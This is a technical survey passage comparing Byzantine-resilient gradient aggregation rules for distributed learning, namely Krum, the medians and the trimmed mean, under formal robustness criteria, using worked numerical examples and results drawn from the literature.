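# Formal robustness criteria for comparing Byzantine-resilient aggregation rules

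## The aggregation rules and what a robustness criterion must certify

Distributed learning means training one machine learning model on many machines at once. A central server holds the model, which is a long list of numbers. In each round, the server sends the current model to n workers, and each worker uses its own share of the data to compute a gradient, a vector whose entries give the rate at which the model's error changes with each number in the list. The server merges the n gradients into one vector and moves the model a small step in the opposite direction. In federated learning, the workers are the data owners' own machines, such as phones or hospital computers, and the raw data stay on those machines. The function F that turns the n received vectors into one is the aggregation rule. In ordinary training, F is the plain mean.

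The plain mean works if every worker sends an honest gradient. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays, biased local data and deliberate attacks as things that can break that assumption. Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it may send any vector. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors.

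*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the same work, sets out the usual threat model. The server is reliable, and up to f of the n workers are Byzantine. The Byzantine workers can coordinate, and the attacker who controls them knows the aggregation rule and the vectors that the honest workers send. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) assumes a stronger attacker. The set of Byzantine workers may change from round to round, and the attacker also knows the server's random bits. This rules out the simple defence of averaging a random subset of the gradients, because the attacker knows which subset the server will draw. In this model, the attacker cannot tamper with the data stored on the workers.

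The number of Byzantine workers, f, must be less than half the total, n. If five of ten workers send 0 and the other five send 1, either group could be the honest one, and no rule can determine which. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes f < n/2 throughout, as does most of the literature.

A single Byzantine worker is enough to ruin the mean. Say the attacker wants the mean to equal some vector U and controls worker n. That worker sends

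$$x_n = nU - (x_1 + \dots + x_{n-1}),$$

the n vectors now add up to nU, and their mean is exactly U. Blanchard and colleagues prove the same for every linear combination with non-zero weights, so fixed reweighting of the workers does not help. Setting the bad worker's weight to zero would help, but only a server that already knew which worker was bad could do it.

### Five alternatives to the mean

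Krum, which its inventors named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, outputs one of the received vectors unchanged. It gives each vector a score, the sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbors, and selects the vector with the lowest score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|x_i - x_j\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{Krum}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = x_{i^*}, \quad i^* \in \arg\min_i s(i),$$

where $N_i$ is the set of nearest neighbors of $x_i$. The output is thus the vector with the most tightly packed company. The restriction to near neighbors matters. If the score ran over all n vectors, two colluding workers could beat it: one sends a huge vector that drags the overall mean far away, and the other sends a vector sitting at that displaced mean, which then has the smallest total squared distance to everything. A more thorough defense would check every subset of n − f vectors and keep the tightest,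 but Blanchard and colleagues reject it because the number of subsets grows exponentially.

The size of $N_i$ differs between papers. The 2017 definition counts the n − f − 2 closest other vectors. Allouah and colleagues count n − f vectors including $x_i$ itself, which leaves n − f − 1 others, one more than in the original. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) also uses n − f and treats the difference from the original as notational, which is not quite right given the original count. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of federated learning among hospitals, and *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) still define Krum with n − f − 2 neighbors.

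Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring vectors where Krum keeps only one:

$$\text{Multi-Krum}_m(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in M} x_i,$$

where M holds the m vectors with the lowest scores. Averaging cancels some of the noise in the individual gradients, which Krum leaves in place. With m = 1 the rule is Krum, and with m = n it is the plain mean, so m is a dial between the two. A common setting is m = n − f, the number of honest workers. The 2017 preprint defines the rule a little differently: run Krum, remove the winner, run Krum again on the rest, and stop while n − m is still larger than 2f + 2. With ten workers and two Byzantine ones, that condition allows at most three selections. The preprint mentions scoring everything once as a cheaper alternative and leaves its resilience unproved, but that cheaper version is the one Bareilles and colleagues analyze and the one meant from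 here on.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the received vectors:

$$\mathrm{GM}(x_1,\dots,x_n) \in \arg\min_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|y - x_i\|.$$

Chen and colleagues note that squaring the distances in this formula gives the mean exactly. Leaving them unsquared protects the rule. A vector's pull on the mean grows in proportion to its distance from the result, but every vector pulls on the geometric median with the same strength, so an attacker whose vector is already far away gains nothing by moving it further.

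The coordinate-wise median handles each entry of the vectors separately. Its k-th entry is the ordinary median of the n received k-th entries:

$$[\mathrm{CWMed}(x_1,\dots,x_n)]_k = \mathrm{median}([x_1]_k, \dots, [x_n]_k).$$

When fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, the median of each coordinate lies between two honest values. But the full output vector can lie outside the convex hull of the input vectors. For example, the coordinate-wise median of (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1) is (1,1,1), which is not a weighted average of the three.

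The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also works entry by entry. It sorts the n values, drops the f smallest and the f largest, and averages the remaining n − 2f:

$$k\text{-th entry of the output} = \frac{z_{f+1} + z_{f+2} + \dots + z_{n-f}}{n-2f},$$

where $z_1 \le z_2 \le \dots \le z_n$ are the n received k-th entries in increasing order. A Byzantine value can survive the trimming, but only if f values above it and f values below it went out. At most f − 1 of the values on either side can be Byzantine, so an honest value sits on each side of the survivor and the damage is limited. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, introduced gradient descent with both coordinate-wise rules and analyzed its statistical error.

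Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean take f as an input, but the two medians do not. Chen and colleagues assume the server knows the number of Byzantine workers, perhaps from statistics on past failures. The server may guess wrong, so *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) defines Krum with n − f̂ neighbors, where f̂ is the server's estimate. The definitions in the following sections mostly take f as given.

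### Honest disagreement and how to measure it

What should a good rule achieve? Immunity to attackers is too weak a demand. Yin and colleagues give the example of a server that always outputs zero: no Byzantine worker can influence it, and it learns nothing. The output also has to be close to what the server would have computed from the honest workers alone. Write S for the honest set, which has n − f members. The target is the honest average,

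$$\bar{x}_S = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \in S} x_i.$$

An aggregation rule cannot hit that target exactly, because honest vectors differ from one another. They differ partly because of sampling noise. Workers usually compute their gradients on small random batches of data, and two batches give two different vectors. Larger batches shrink this noise, with its standard deviation inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. Honest vectors also differ because workers hold different data. A hospital with unusual patients computes an unusual gradient however large its batches are, and Allouah and colleagues stress that a server can confuse such an honest outlier with an attacker. An attacker can also avoid detection by sending a vector that falls within the spread of the honest ones.

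This problem gets worse when honest vectors fall into clusters. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes how the geometric median can then land on a compromise point that matches no worker's direction, while Krum may jump from one cluster to another between rounds or select an attacker placed in the middle.

A fixed tolerance, such as "the output must lie within 0.1 of the honest average", would therefore make no sense. If all honest vectors coincide, they form a majority, and Bareilles and colleagues argue that any reasonable rule should return their common value with no error at all. If they lie far apart, some error is unavoidable. The size of the error only means something next to the spread of the honest vectors, and there are several ways to put a number on that spread. The honest variance is the mean squared distance from the honest average,

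$$\Sigma_S = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \in S} d_i^2, \qquad d_i = \|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|,$$

and the honest diameter is the largest distance between two honest vectors,

$$\max_{i,j \in S}\|x_i - x_j\|.$$

A lone outlier affects the diameter and the variance differently. If seven honest workers send 0 and an eighth sends 1, the diameter is 1, the same as if the workers had split evenly between 0 and 1. The variance is 7/64, about 0.11, compared with 0.25 for the even split.

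Both quantities describe the vectors of one round. Proofs about a whole training run need a limit that holds at every model the server might reach, and for that Allouah and colleagues use a standard assumption, bounded heterogeneity. Let $g_i(\theta)$ be worker i's true gradient at model θ, computed on all of its data without sampling, and let $\bar{g}_S(\theta)$ be the average of these gradients over the honest workers. The assumption is that some number G satisfies

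$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \in S}\|g_i(\theta) - \bar{g}_S(\theta)\|^2 \le G^2 \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

So G² bounds the honest variance of the true gradients. If all honest workers hold the same data, G is zero. If they compute gradients on random batches, sampling noise adds further variation to the vectors they send. G² doesn't include this noise, so proofs need a separate bound for it.

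### A ten-worker example

In a small example, n = 10 workers each send a single number as their vector, and f = 2 of them are Byzantine. Four honest workers send −1, the other four send +1, and both Byzantine workers also send +1. Allouah and colleagues use inputs of this form in a proof about Krum and the medians. The honest average is 0 and every honest value is at distance 1 from it, so the honest variance is 1. The honest diameter is 2.

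The server receives four copies of −1 and six of +1. In sorted order the fifth and sixth values are both +1, so the median is 1. The geometric median is also 1 because the two rules coincide in one dimension. The trimmed mean drops two values at each end, leaving two copies of −1 and four of +1, whose average is 2/6 = 1/3. For Krum with n − f = 8 neighbors, a vector at +1 has six neighbors (itself included) at distance 0 and two at distance 2, for a score of 8. A vector at −1 has four at distance 0 and four at distance 2, for a score of 16, so Krum outputs 1. The older count of n − f − 2 neighbors gives scores of 4 and 12 and the same output. Multi-Krum with m = 8 averages all six copies of +1 and two of −1, so its output is 4/8 = 1/2. The plain mean is 2/10 = 0.2.

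On this input the plain mean comes closest to the honest average, and Krum and the medians do worst. They side with the +1 camp, which two impostors have turned into a majority, and drop the four honest workers at −1 altogether. The mean gets off lightly because its error is f/n times the distance between the Byzantine average and the honest average. Here that is 0.2 times 1. Nothing in the threat model limits the distance, though. Suppose that one of the two Byzantine workers sends 9,999 in place of +1 and the other eight honest workers and the second attacker send what they sent before:

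| Rule | Both attackers send +1 | One sends +1, one sends 9,999 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric median | 1 | 1 |
| Krum | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The attacker can move the mean to any value, but the outputs of the other rules barely change. Multi-Krum's output even improves, because the attacker has given up a vote for +1.

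Label poisoning is a realistic example of a mild attack. The attackers can corrupt only the labels in their training data and must otherwise follow the protocol, so the vectors they send stay bounded. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that under this restriction, and with sufficiently heterogeneous data, the learning error of the plain mean is order-optimal, meaning within a constant factor of the best possible. In the paper's experiments, robust rules did not always beat the mean. A ranking based on one or a few attacks can therefore overrate or underrate a rule. The definitions that follow give guarantees against arbitrary Byzantine vectors.

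The example also shows how much error is unavoidable. The server receives ten numbers and does not know which two come from Byzantine workers. If both Byzantine workers are at +1, the honest average is 0. If there is one in each camp, it is 0.25, and if both are at −1, it is 0.5. The received numbers are identical in all three cases, so any deterministic rule must give the same output in each, and its error will be at least 0.25 in at least one of them. This ambiguity would be smaller if the honest workers agreed more closely, so it is natural to measure a rule's error relative to the spread of the honest values.

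A formal robustness criterion must specify how to measure a rule's error and what to compare it with. The error can be the angle between the rule's expected output and the true gradient, which determines whether a small step goes downhill on average, or the distance from the output to the honest average. It can be compared with the variance or diameter of the honest vectors, or with the expected squared distance between two of them. The criterion must also specify whether the bound holds for every possible input or only in expectation over the random sampling of data and any randomness inside the rule. The four definitions in the literature, (α,f)-Byzantine resilience, (δ,c)-robust aggregation, (f,λ)-resilient averaging and (f,κ)-robustness, each combine these options differently.

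## (α,f)-Byzantine resilience: a bound on the angle to the true gradient

The oldest of the four criteria comes from the 2017 work that introduced Krum. It starts from what gradient descent needs, which is that each step goes downhill on average. The setting is narrower than the general threat model. All honest workers sample from the same data, so their vectors are independent copies of one random vector V, whose mean is the true gradient g. The f Byzantine vectors may be anything and may depend on the honest ones. Write F for the rule's output and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the random sampling. For an angle α of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, Blanchard and colleagues call a rule (α,f)-Byzantine resilient if two conditions hold wherever the Byzantine vectors sit in the list:

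$$\text{(i)}\quad \langle \mathbb{E}F,\, g\rangle \;\ge\; (1-\sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 \;>\; 0,$$

(ii) for r = 2, 3 and 4, $\mathbb{E}\|F\|^r$ is at most a linear combination of terms $\mathbb{E}\|V\|^{r_1}\cdots\mathbb{E}\|V\|^{r_k}$ with $r_1+\dots+r_k=r$.

Condition (i) requires the projection of the expected output onto g to be at least (1 − sin α)‖g‖. The sine comes from the case where the expected output lies in a ball of radius r < ‖g‖ around g. Its projection onto g is then at least ‖g‖ − r, which equals (1 − r/‖g‖)‖g‖, and r/‖g‖ is the sine of the largest angle that any vector in the ball can make with g.

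Any expected output in the ball satisfies condition (i), but an output can satisfy condition (i) without being in the ball, so the definition bounds the angle only loosely. Take g = (1, 0) and sin α = 0.5, so α is 30 degrees. An expected output of (0.5, 10) satisfies condition (i), although it makes an angle of about 87 degrees with g. The definition doesn't control length tightly either. A rule that outputs 1,000 times Krum's vector meets the definition whenever Krum does, because the linear combination in condition (ii) may have any constants. The criterion certifies that training makes progress, but a rule can meet it with an output far from the honest average.

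### What the convergence proof uses

Each condition handles one part of a standard calculation. Let Q be the cost that training tries to lower, θ the current model, γ the step size and L a limit on how fast the gradient changes from one model to another. Then

$$Q(\theta-\gamma F) \;\le\; Q(\theta) - \gamma\langle \nabla Q(\theta), F\rangle + \tfrac{L}{2}\gamma^2\|F\|^2.$$

By condition (i), the middle term lowers the cost by at least γ(1 − sin α)‖g‖² on average. The last term can raise the cost, but the r = 2 case of condition (ii) limits the increase. The increase scales with γ² and the decrease with γ, so the decrease is larger when γ is small enough. The third and fourth moments are needed earlier in the proof, to show that θ stays bounded. That step tracks the square of the amount by which ‖θ‖² exceeds a fixed level D, and expanding this quantity after one update produces ‖F‖³ and ‖F‖⁴.

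Blanchard and colleagues prove that the sequence of gradients converges to zero with probability one under several assumptions. The cost must be non-negative and three times continuously differentiable. The step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, and honest gradients must be unbiased, with moments that grow in a controlled way. Far from the origin, the gradient must stay away from zero and point roughly along θ, so that descent moves the model back toward the origin. Finally, the resilience condition must hold at every model with the same α, which must be below 90 degrees. The result doesn't guarantee that training finds a minimum, which can't be expected for a non-convex cost even without attackers.

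The model stays in a bounded region, so the cost has bounded derivatives there, and the cost converges. The sum of γ‖∇Q‖² over all rounds is therefore finite. The proof also shows that the gradient norm converges, and since the step sizes γ sum to infinity, its limit must be zero.

Blanchard and colleagues say that this proof uses no property of Krum except its (α,f)-resilience. The first stage requires a slightly stronger property, that the angle between the expected output and the gradient is at most α. This follows from the ball but not from condition (i), as the example above shows.

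### Krum's certificate

Let d be the number of entries in a gradient and write the expected squared distance between an honest vector and g as dσ². The total noise, √d·σ, is then the typical distance of an honest vector from the true gradient. Krum's theorem requires n > 2f + 2 and η(n,f)·√d·σ < ‖g‖, where

$$\eta(n,f)^2 = 2(n-f) \;+\; 2f\cdot\frac{(n-f-2)+f\,(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}.$$

Under these conditions Krum is (α,f)-Byzantine resilient with

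$$\sin\alpha = \frac{\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma}{\|g\|}.$$

With n = 10 and f = 2, the fraction is (6 + 2·7)/4 = 5, so η² = 2·8 + 4·5 = 36 and η = 6. The certificate exists only if the norm of the true gradient is more than six times the total noise.

The proof bounds the distance from Krum's expected output to g by comparing the winning vector with the average of its honest neighbors. This is easy if the winner is honest, because the expected squared distance between two honest vectors is 2dσ², so the winner's expected squared distance from that average is at most about 2dσ².

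A Byzantine vector can be anywhere, but if it is selected, its score is no higher than that of any honest vector. Its distances to its honest neighbors therefore cannot be large unless every honest score is large too. Byzantine vectors may be among an honest vector's n − f − 2 neighbors, but they cannot raise its score without limit. Of the f + 1 other vectors outside the neighborhood, at most f are Byzantine, so at least one honest vector is at least as far away as every neighbor. The distance to that vector bounds the distance to any Byzantine neighbor. The resulting bound contains only distances between honest vectors, which the attacker cannot control. The requirement n > 2f + 2 guarantees that a selected Byzantine vector has at least one honest neighbor.

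Condition (ii) follows from the same reasoning, which shows that the norm of any vector Krum can select is at most a constant times the sum of the honest vectors' norms.

The constant 36 is loose because the proof adds up the cases as though every candidate were certain to be selected. Eight honest candidates at 2dσ² each contribute 16dσ², and two Byzantine candidates at 10dσ² each contribute 20dσ². The proof also wrongly treats the average of the selected candidate's honest neighbors as having mean g. Krum picks those neighbors by their values, so if the noise is skewed, they cluster away from the mean. Bounding the distance from that average to g separately, and counting the Byzantine case once, gives at most (8 + (√10 + √2)²)dσ² ≈ 29dσ², so the stated bound of 36dσ² still holds for n = 10 and f = 2.

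This accounting makes the constant η grow quickly. With ten workers, η is about 4.5 for f = 0, 4.8 for f = 1, 6 for f = 2 and 9.1 for f = 3, the largest f that the theorem allows. Even with no attackers, the guarantee requires a gradient 4.5 times as long as the noise. If the Byzantine fraction stays at one fifth and the number of workers grows to 100, η rises from 6 to about 36. Adding workers thus weakens the guarantee in proportion to their number, whereas it improves a plain mean of honest gradients. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller factor was possible.

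They also sketch a proof for the version of Multi-Krum that reruns Krum after removing each winner. Bareilles and colleagues say that Multi-Krum had no proof before theirs, which is true only of the version that scores all vectors once. The 2017 proposition gives the iterated rule the same α as Krum, so the guarantee does not reflect the benefit of averaging several vectors. It also assumes that n is large enough for η to rise with n, which is not the case with ten workers. With f = 2, η² is 36 for ten vectors, 36.7 for nine and 40 for eight, so the second and third runs of Krum have slightly worse constants than the first.

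### The variance-to-norm condition

Nobody can check condition (i) directly, because it involves whatever the Byzantine workers send. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, therefore work with the inequality that Krum's theorem requires and that other rules share with different constants. They call it the variance-to-norm condition:

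$$\eta_F(n,f)^2\;\mathbb{E}\|V-g\|^2 \;<\; \|g\|^2 .$$

Here $\eta_F$ is a constant specific to the rule F. The condition is sufficient for (α,f)-resilience, but a rule may be resilient without it. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes it as the only existing technique for testing resilience in theory. It is no longer the only one, because the later (f,κ)-robustness criterion implies (α,f)-resilience and gives a sharper angle bound.

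Larger batches help satisfy the condition by reducing the noise, but the required batch can be very large. If the noise from a single training example is ten times as long as the gradient, then for Krum with ten workers and two attackers, each honest worker needs a batch of more than (6 × 10)² = 3,600 examples. If the gradient halves in length during training, the required batch size quadruples.

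Near a stationary point, a model where the gradient is zero, no finite batch is large enough to satisfy the condition unless the noise vanishes too. Guerraoui and colleagues prove this for training with differential privacy, where each honest worker adds random noise to its gradient so that an observer cannot work out whether any single record was in its data. If each entry receives noise of variance s², the total noise is at least √d·s at every model. The gradient's norm is at most L times the distance to the stationary point, so the condition fails within a distance of $\eta_F\sqrt{d}\,s/L$. This holds for every aggregation rule with a positive constant $\eta_F$. The argument uses only the fact that the privacy noise never vanishes, so it also applies to ordinary sampling noise whose variance stays above some positive level near the stationary point.

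The convergence theorem assumes the inequality at every model and concludes that the gradient goes to zero, which requires the noise to go to zero as well. Blanchard and colleagues recognize this difficulty and interpret their result more modestly: training reaches a basin where the gradient has norm at most η√d·σ and the cost is almost flat. Inside that basin, the attackers can use the noise to steer the server.

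Guerraoui and colleagues prove a theorem under the weaker reading, requiring the variance-to-norm condition only at models where the gradient is longer than a threshold τ. After T steps, the smallest expected squared gradient norm is then at most the larger of τ² and a term that shrinks like log T/√T. Without privacy noise, if v² bounds the variance of the honest gradients, τ = $\eta_F v$ suffices. For Krum with n = 10 and f = 2, this gives τ² = 36v², so the bound never falls below 36v², however long training runs.

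They then tested the theory on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with 15 workers and a network of 79,510 parameters. In the harder settings, private training under attack needed batches of at least 1,000 examples to match its accuracy with batches of about 50 and no attack. But it also reached reasonable accuracy in cases that violated even the relaxed condition. They suggest that the condition may be too strict, or that the attacks in use may be weaker than the worst case. Guerraoui and colleagues have since added a note that describes (α,f)-resilience as a "restrictive model" and points to a newer analysis.

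The second restriction is that honest gradients must be identically distributed. If hospitals hold differently distributed data, their true gradients differ at any batch size, so there is no common g to use in condition (i). The definition therefore does not cover many federated learning systems.

### Constants for other rules, and why α ranks them badly

The appendix of the 2021 paper gives constants for several rules. The constant for minimum-diameter averaging, the mean of the tightest subset of n − f vectors, is √8·f/(n − f). Blanchard and colleagues rejected this rule because it takes too much computation. The constant for the coordinate-wise median is √(n − f). Bulyan, which runs Krum repeatedly and then applies a kind of trimmed mean to the selected vectors, has the same constant as Krum but needs n ≥ 4f + 3, or at least eleven workers for f = 2. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant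 SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) prove a constant of √(n − f)·(2n − 2f)/(n − 2f) for the geometric median. They also give a constant of √(10(n − f)) for their own mean-around-median, which averages the n − f values closest to the median in each coordinate.

| Rule | n = 10, f = 2 | n = 20, f = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2.83 | 3.74 |
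| Krum | 6.00 | 14.42 |
| Geometric median | 7.54 | 13.10 |
| Mean-around-median | 8.94 | 11.83 |

A smaller constant means the certificate tolerates more noise. In the ten-worker example, minimum-diameter averaging ranks first by a wide margin, followed by the coordinate-wise median and then Krum. With twenty workers and six attackers, Krum drops to last. The 2021 paper lists no constant for the trimmed mean or single-scoring Multi-Krum.

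The constants in this table are of limited use for choosing a rule, because they come from upper bounds and so partly reflect how tight each proof is. For example, the coordinate-wise median's constant, √(n − f), falls as f grows, from 3.16 with no attackers among ten workers to 2.45 with four. This decrease comes from the proof rather than from any improvement in the rule. In each coordinate the median lies between two honest values, so its error is at most the largest honest deviation. The proof then replaces that largest deviation with the sum over all honest workers, which has fewer terms when there are more attackers.

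Experiments by Xie and colleagues also conflict with the ranking. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits with 20 workers, six of which sent the negative sum of all honest gradients multiplied by a huge number. Of the four rules from the table that they tested, the coordinate-wise median has the smallest constant in this setting and Krum the largest. Yet the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median converged to bad solutions. Krum was slow but reached full accuracy, and mean-around-median trained as if there were no attack. In each coordinate the six attackers are on the same side, so the median falls between the fourth and fifth of the fourteen honest values. That point can easily have the wrong sign if the noise is large compared with the gradient. These results don't contradict the theorems, which give no guarantee when the gradient is small relative to the noise.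 Results from one attack are also weak evidence for ranking the rules.

The angle α is an even worse measure for comparing rules than the constant. Its sine is a constant multiplied by the noise and divided by ‖g‖, and neither the noise nor ‖g‖ is a property of the rule. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless suggests that α and f, because they vary between rules, give a sense of how robust one rule is compared with another.

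Suppose honest workers in the ten-worker example send g − 1 or g + 1 with equal probability, so that the total noise is 1. For g = 100, Krum's sin α is 0.06, an angle of 3.4 degrees. For g = 10, sin α is 0.6, an angle of 37 degrees. For g = 5, sin α would be 1.2, so the certificate no longer applies. Krum's error is the same in all three cases, because shifting every vector by the same amount shifts its output by that amount. The original example, with four honest workers at −1 and four at +1, corresponds to g = 0, where no rule can satisfy condition (i) because the inner product cannot be positive.

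The certificate exists for g = 10, but it is weak. The honest values are all 9 or 11, yet the theorem guarantees only that Krum's expected output is at least 4. If four honest workers send 9, four send 11 and both attackers send 11, Krum outputs 11.

### Attacks on entries instead of workers

So far the attacker has controlled whole workers. Xie and colleagues instead let the attacker alter individual numbers on their way to the server. They arrange the received gradients as a table with n rows, one per worker, and d columns, one per entry. The classic model confines all arbitrary values to the same f rows, whereas theirs allows up to f arbitrary values in each column, in rows that may differ from column to column. A rule is dimensionally (α,f)-Byzantine resilient if it meets conditions (i) and (ii) against every such attack. This requirement is stricter than the original because the classic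 model is a special case.

Krum can violate the angle bound if an attacker corrupts different entries in different workers' vectors. With ten workers and ten entries per vector, the attacker can corrupt the first entry of the first worker's vector, the second entry of the second worker's vector, and so on. This changes only ten of the hundred numbers, one in each position, but every vector now contains a corrupted entry. Krum outputs one of the received vectors unchanged, so its output contains a corrupted entry too. The attacker can make that entry so large and negative that the inner product with g falls below zero. The same argument applies to any rule that selects a single received vector.

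The coordinate-wise median passes with the same constant as before, √(n − f), because its proof already treats each column separately. Mean-around-median also passes. The trimmed mean works column by column too, and every value it keeps lies between two honest values, so the same reasoning applies.

Xie and colleagues tested the difference by corrupting one of the 20 received numbers in each of the first 1,000 entries, flipping four of its bits, including the sign bit. Training succeeded only with the coordinate-wise median and mean-around-median. With Krum and Multi-Krum, it got stuck at bad solutions for every value of f they tried. In another test, they spread the model over 20 servers and multiplied each number arriving at one of them by −10²⁰ with a probability of 0.05 percent. A stretch of 10,000 entries then contains about five corrupted values on average, so hardly any long vector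 arrives intact, and only the same two rules worked. The stronger property matters when memory is faulty or a network link is compromised, but it adds no protection against attackers who control only whole workers.

Researchers still use the classic definition to certify new variants of Krum. García-Márquez and colleagues apply a rule such as Krum separately to each layer of a neural network, so that large layers do not dominate small ones, and prove that a resilient rule stays resilient when applied this way. They report accuracy gains of up to 16 percent, and their experiments include clients with differing data, which the definition does not cover. *FORTA* (Shahul and Harshan, 2025) adapts Krum to a system that hides individual updates from the server. The server reconstructs the difference vector for each pair of updates, with a small numerical error, and computes Krum's distance from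 it. *FORTA* also adjusts each worker's score according to how often the reconstruction step flags that worker as suspicious. Shahul and Harshan give a condition under which the modified rule has a smaller α than Krum, but they use only the inner-product half of the definition and leave a convergence proof to future work.

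## (δ,c)-robust aggregators and averaging in random buckets

The (α,f) criterion limits an angle, and a rule can meet it with an output far from the honest average. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, limit the distance to the honest average itself. Their definition has two parameters. The breakdown point $\delta_{\max}$, at most 1/2, is the largest Byzantine fraction that the rule must tolerate, and the constant c measures the rule's accuracy. Suppose that the honest vectors are independent random vectors and that some number ρ satisfies

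$$\mathbb{E}\|x_i - x_j\|^2 \le \rho^2 \quad \text{for every fixed pair } i, j \in S.$$

The rule F is a $(\delta_{\max}, c)$-robust aggregator if, for every Byzantine fraction δ up to $\delta_{\max}$,

$$\mathbb{E}\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \le c\,\delta\,\rho^2.$$

The expectations are over the sampling of the honest vectors and any randomness in F. A "fixed" pair is one chosen before the sampling. Otherwise one could pick the two vectors that happened to land farthest apart, and their expected distance can be much larger than ρ.

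Classical robust statistics judged an estimator mainly by its breakdown point, the fraction of bad data at which its output can become arbitrarily large. Karimireddy and colleagues consider this too weak for training, because a bounded output can still be poor. Their bound also avoids two faults of the angle α. It does not depend on the length of the true gradient, because adding the same vector to every input leaves ρ unchanged, and it excludes a rule that outputs 1,000 times Krum's vector.

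In the ten-worker example the honest values are fixed numbers, so we can drop the expectations. The honest diameter of 2 gives ρ² = 4, so δρ² = 0.8 when δ = 0.2. Krum and both medians have a squared error of 1, which requires c ≥ 1/0.8 = 1.25. The trimmed mean has a squared error of 1/9, which requires c ≥ 0.139, and Multi-Krum with m = 8 requires c ≥ 0.31. These are only lower bounds, because another attack may require a larger c. The plain mean requires only c ≥ 0.05 here, but no finite c works for it in general, because an attacker can move it anywhere.

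No rule can bring c to zero. The ten numbers in the example are consistent with an honest average of either 0 or 0.5. Any output, even a randomized one, therefore has an expected squared error of at least 1/16 in one of the two cases, so c is at least 0.078 for every rule. Karimireddy and colleagues state more generally that for some honest distributions every rule has an error of order δρ², and that the error can be unlimited when δ exceeds 1/2. A better rule can lower c, but the bound stays proportional to δρ², even with more workers at the same δ.

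### Exact recovery without attackers

With no Byzantine workers, δ is 0, so the right-hand side of the bound is 0 whatever the value of c. The output must then equal the mean of the vectors, however scattered they are.

The medians and Krum fail this requirement. In the simplest counterexample of Karimireddy and colleagues, an odd number of honest workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, and the plain average approaches it as the number of workers grows. Krum and the coordinate-wise median still output +1 or −1, no matter how many workers there are.

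A server that knew it had no attackers would simply use the mean, so the case δ = 0 may look academic. But a rule that fails there also does badly when attackers are few. Take 100 workers in place of ten and keep two attackers. Let 49 honest workers send −1, 49 send +1, and both attackers send +1. Krum and the medians still output 1, but δρ² has fallen to 0.08. The table gives the smallest c that each input allows:

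| Rule | n = 10, f = 2 | n = 100, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, coordinate-wise median, geometric median | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | 0.31 | 0.021 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.139 | 0.005 |

The values in the first row keep growing with n, so no single constant c works for every number of workers. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum with m = n − f avoid this problem because both reduce to the plain mean when f = 0.

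The failure can also occur when honest workers' values follow a single-peaked but skewed distribution. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of the density $3x^{-4}$ for x ≥ 1, which has a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. The gap of 0.24 remains even with infinitely many samples. They argue that gradients in deep learning often have such long tails. For ordinary image tasks with large batches, they expect the noise to be close to Gaussian, in which case medians and Krum may suffice.

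The experiment used handwritten digits, with each digit class half as frequent as the one before it. Sixteen honest workers each computed gradients on one image at a time from shuffled data. Gradients from images of the same digit resemble each other, so most of the vectors in a round came from the two most common classes, and Krum and the medians kept selecting among those. Their accuracy stopped near 75 percent, the share of those two classes in the data, while the trimmed mean was not limited in this way.

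Larger batches cure this failure when all workers draw from the same data, because every batch then contains a mixture of digits. They don't cure it if each worker holds different digits. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained on imbalanced digits without any attackers and compared shuffled data with data split by digit:

| Rule | Accuracy, shuffled data | Accuracy, data split by digit |
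|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% |

When the data differ greatly between workers, no single worker is representative, so a rule that selects the most typical vector ignores most of the training set.

Attackers can exploit this without sending anything unusual. In the mimic attack, which the same paper introduces, every Byzantine worker copies one honest worker. The server cannot filter out the copies because they are valid honest vectors, and they give the chosen worker extra weight. The ten-worker example is a mimic attack in which two attackers copy a worker at +1. With five mimics among 25 workers and data split by digit, accuracy was 37 percent for Krum, 64 percent for the coordinate-wise median, 79 percent for the geometric median and 93 percent for plain averaging.

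### Centered clipping and the agnostic definition

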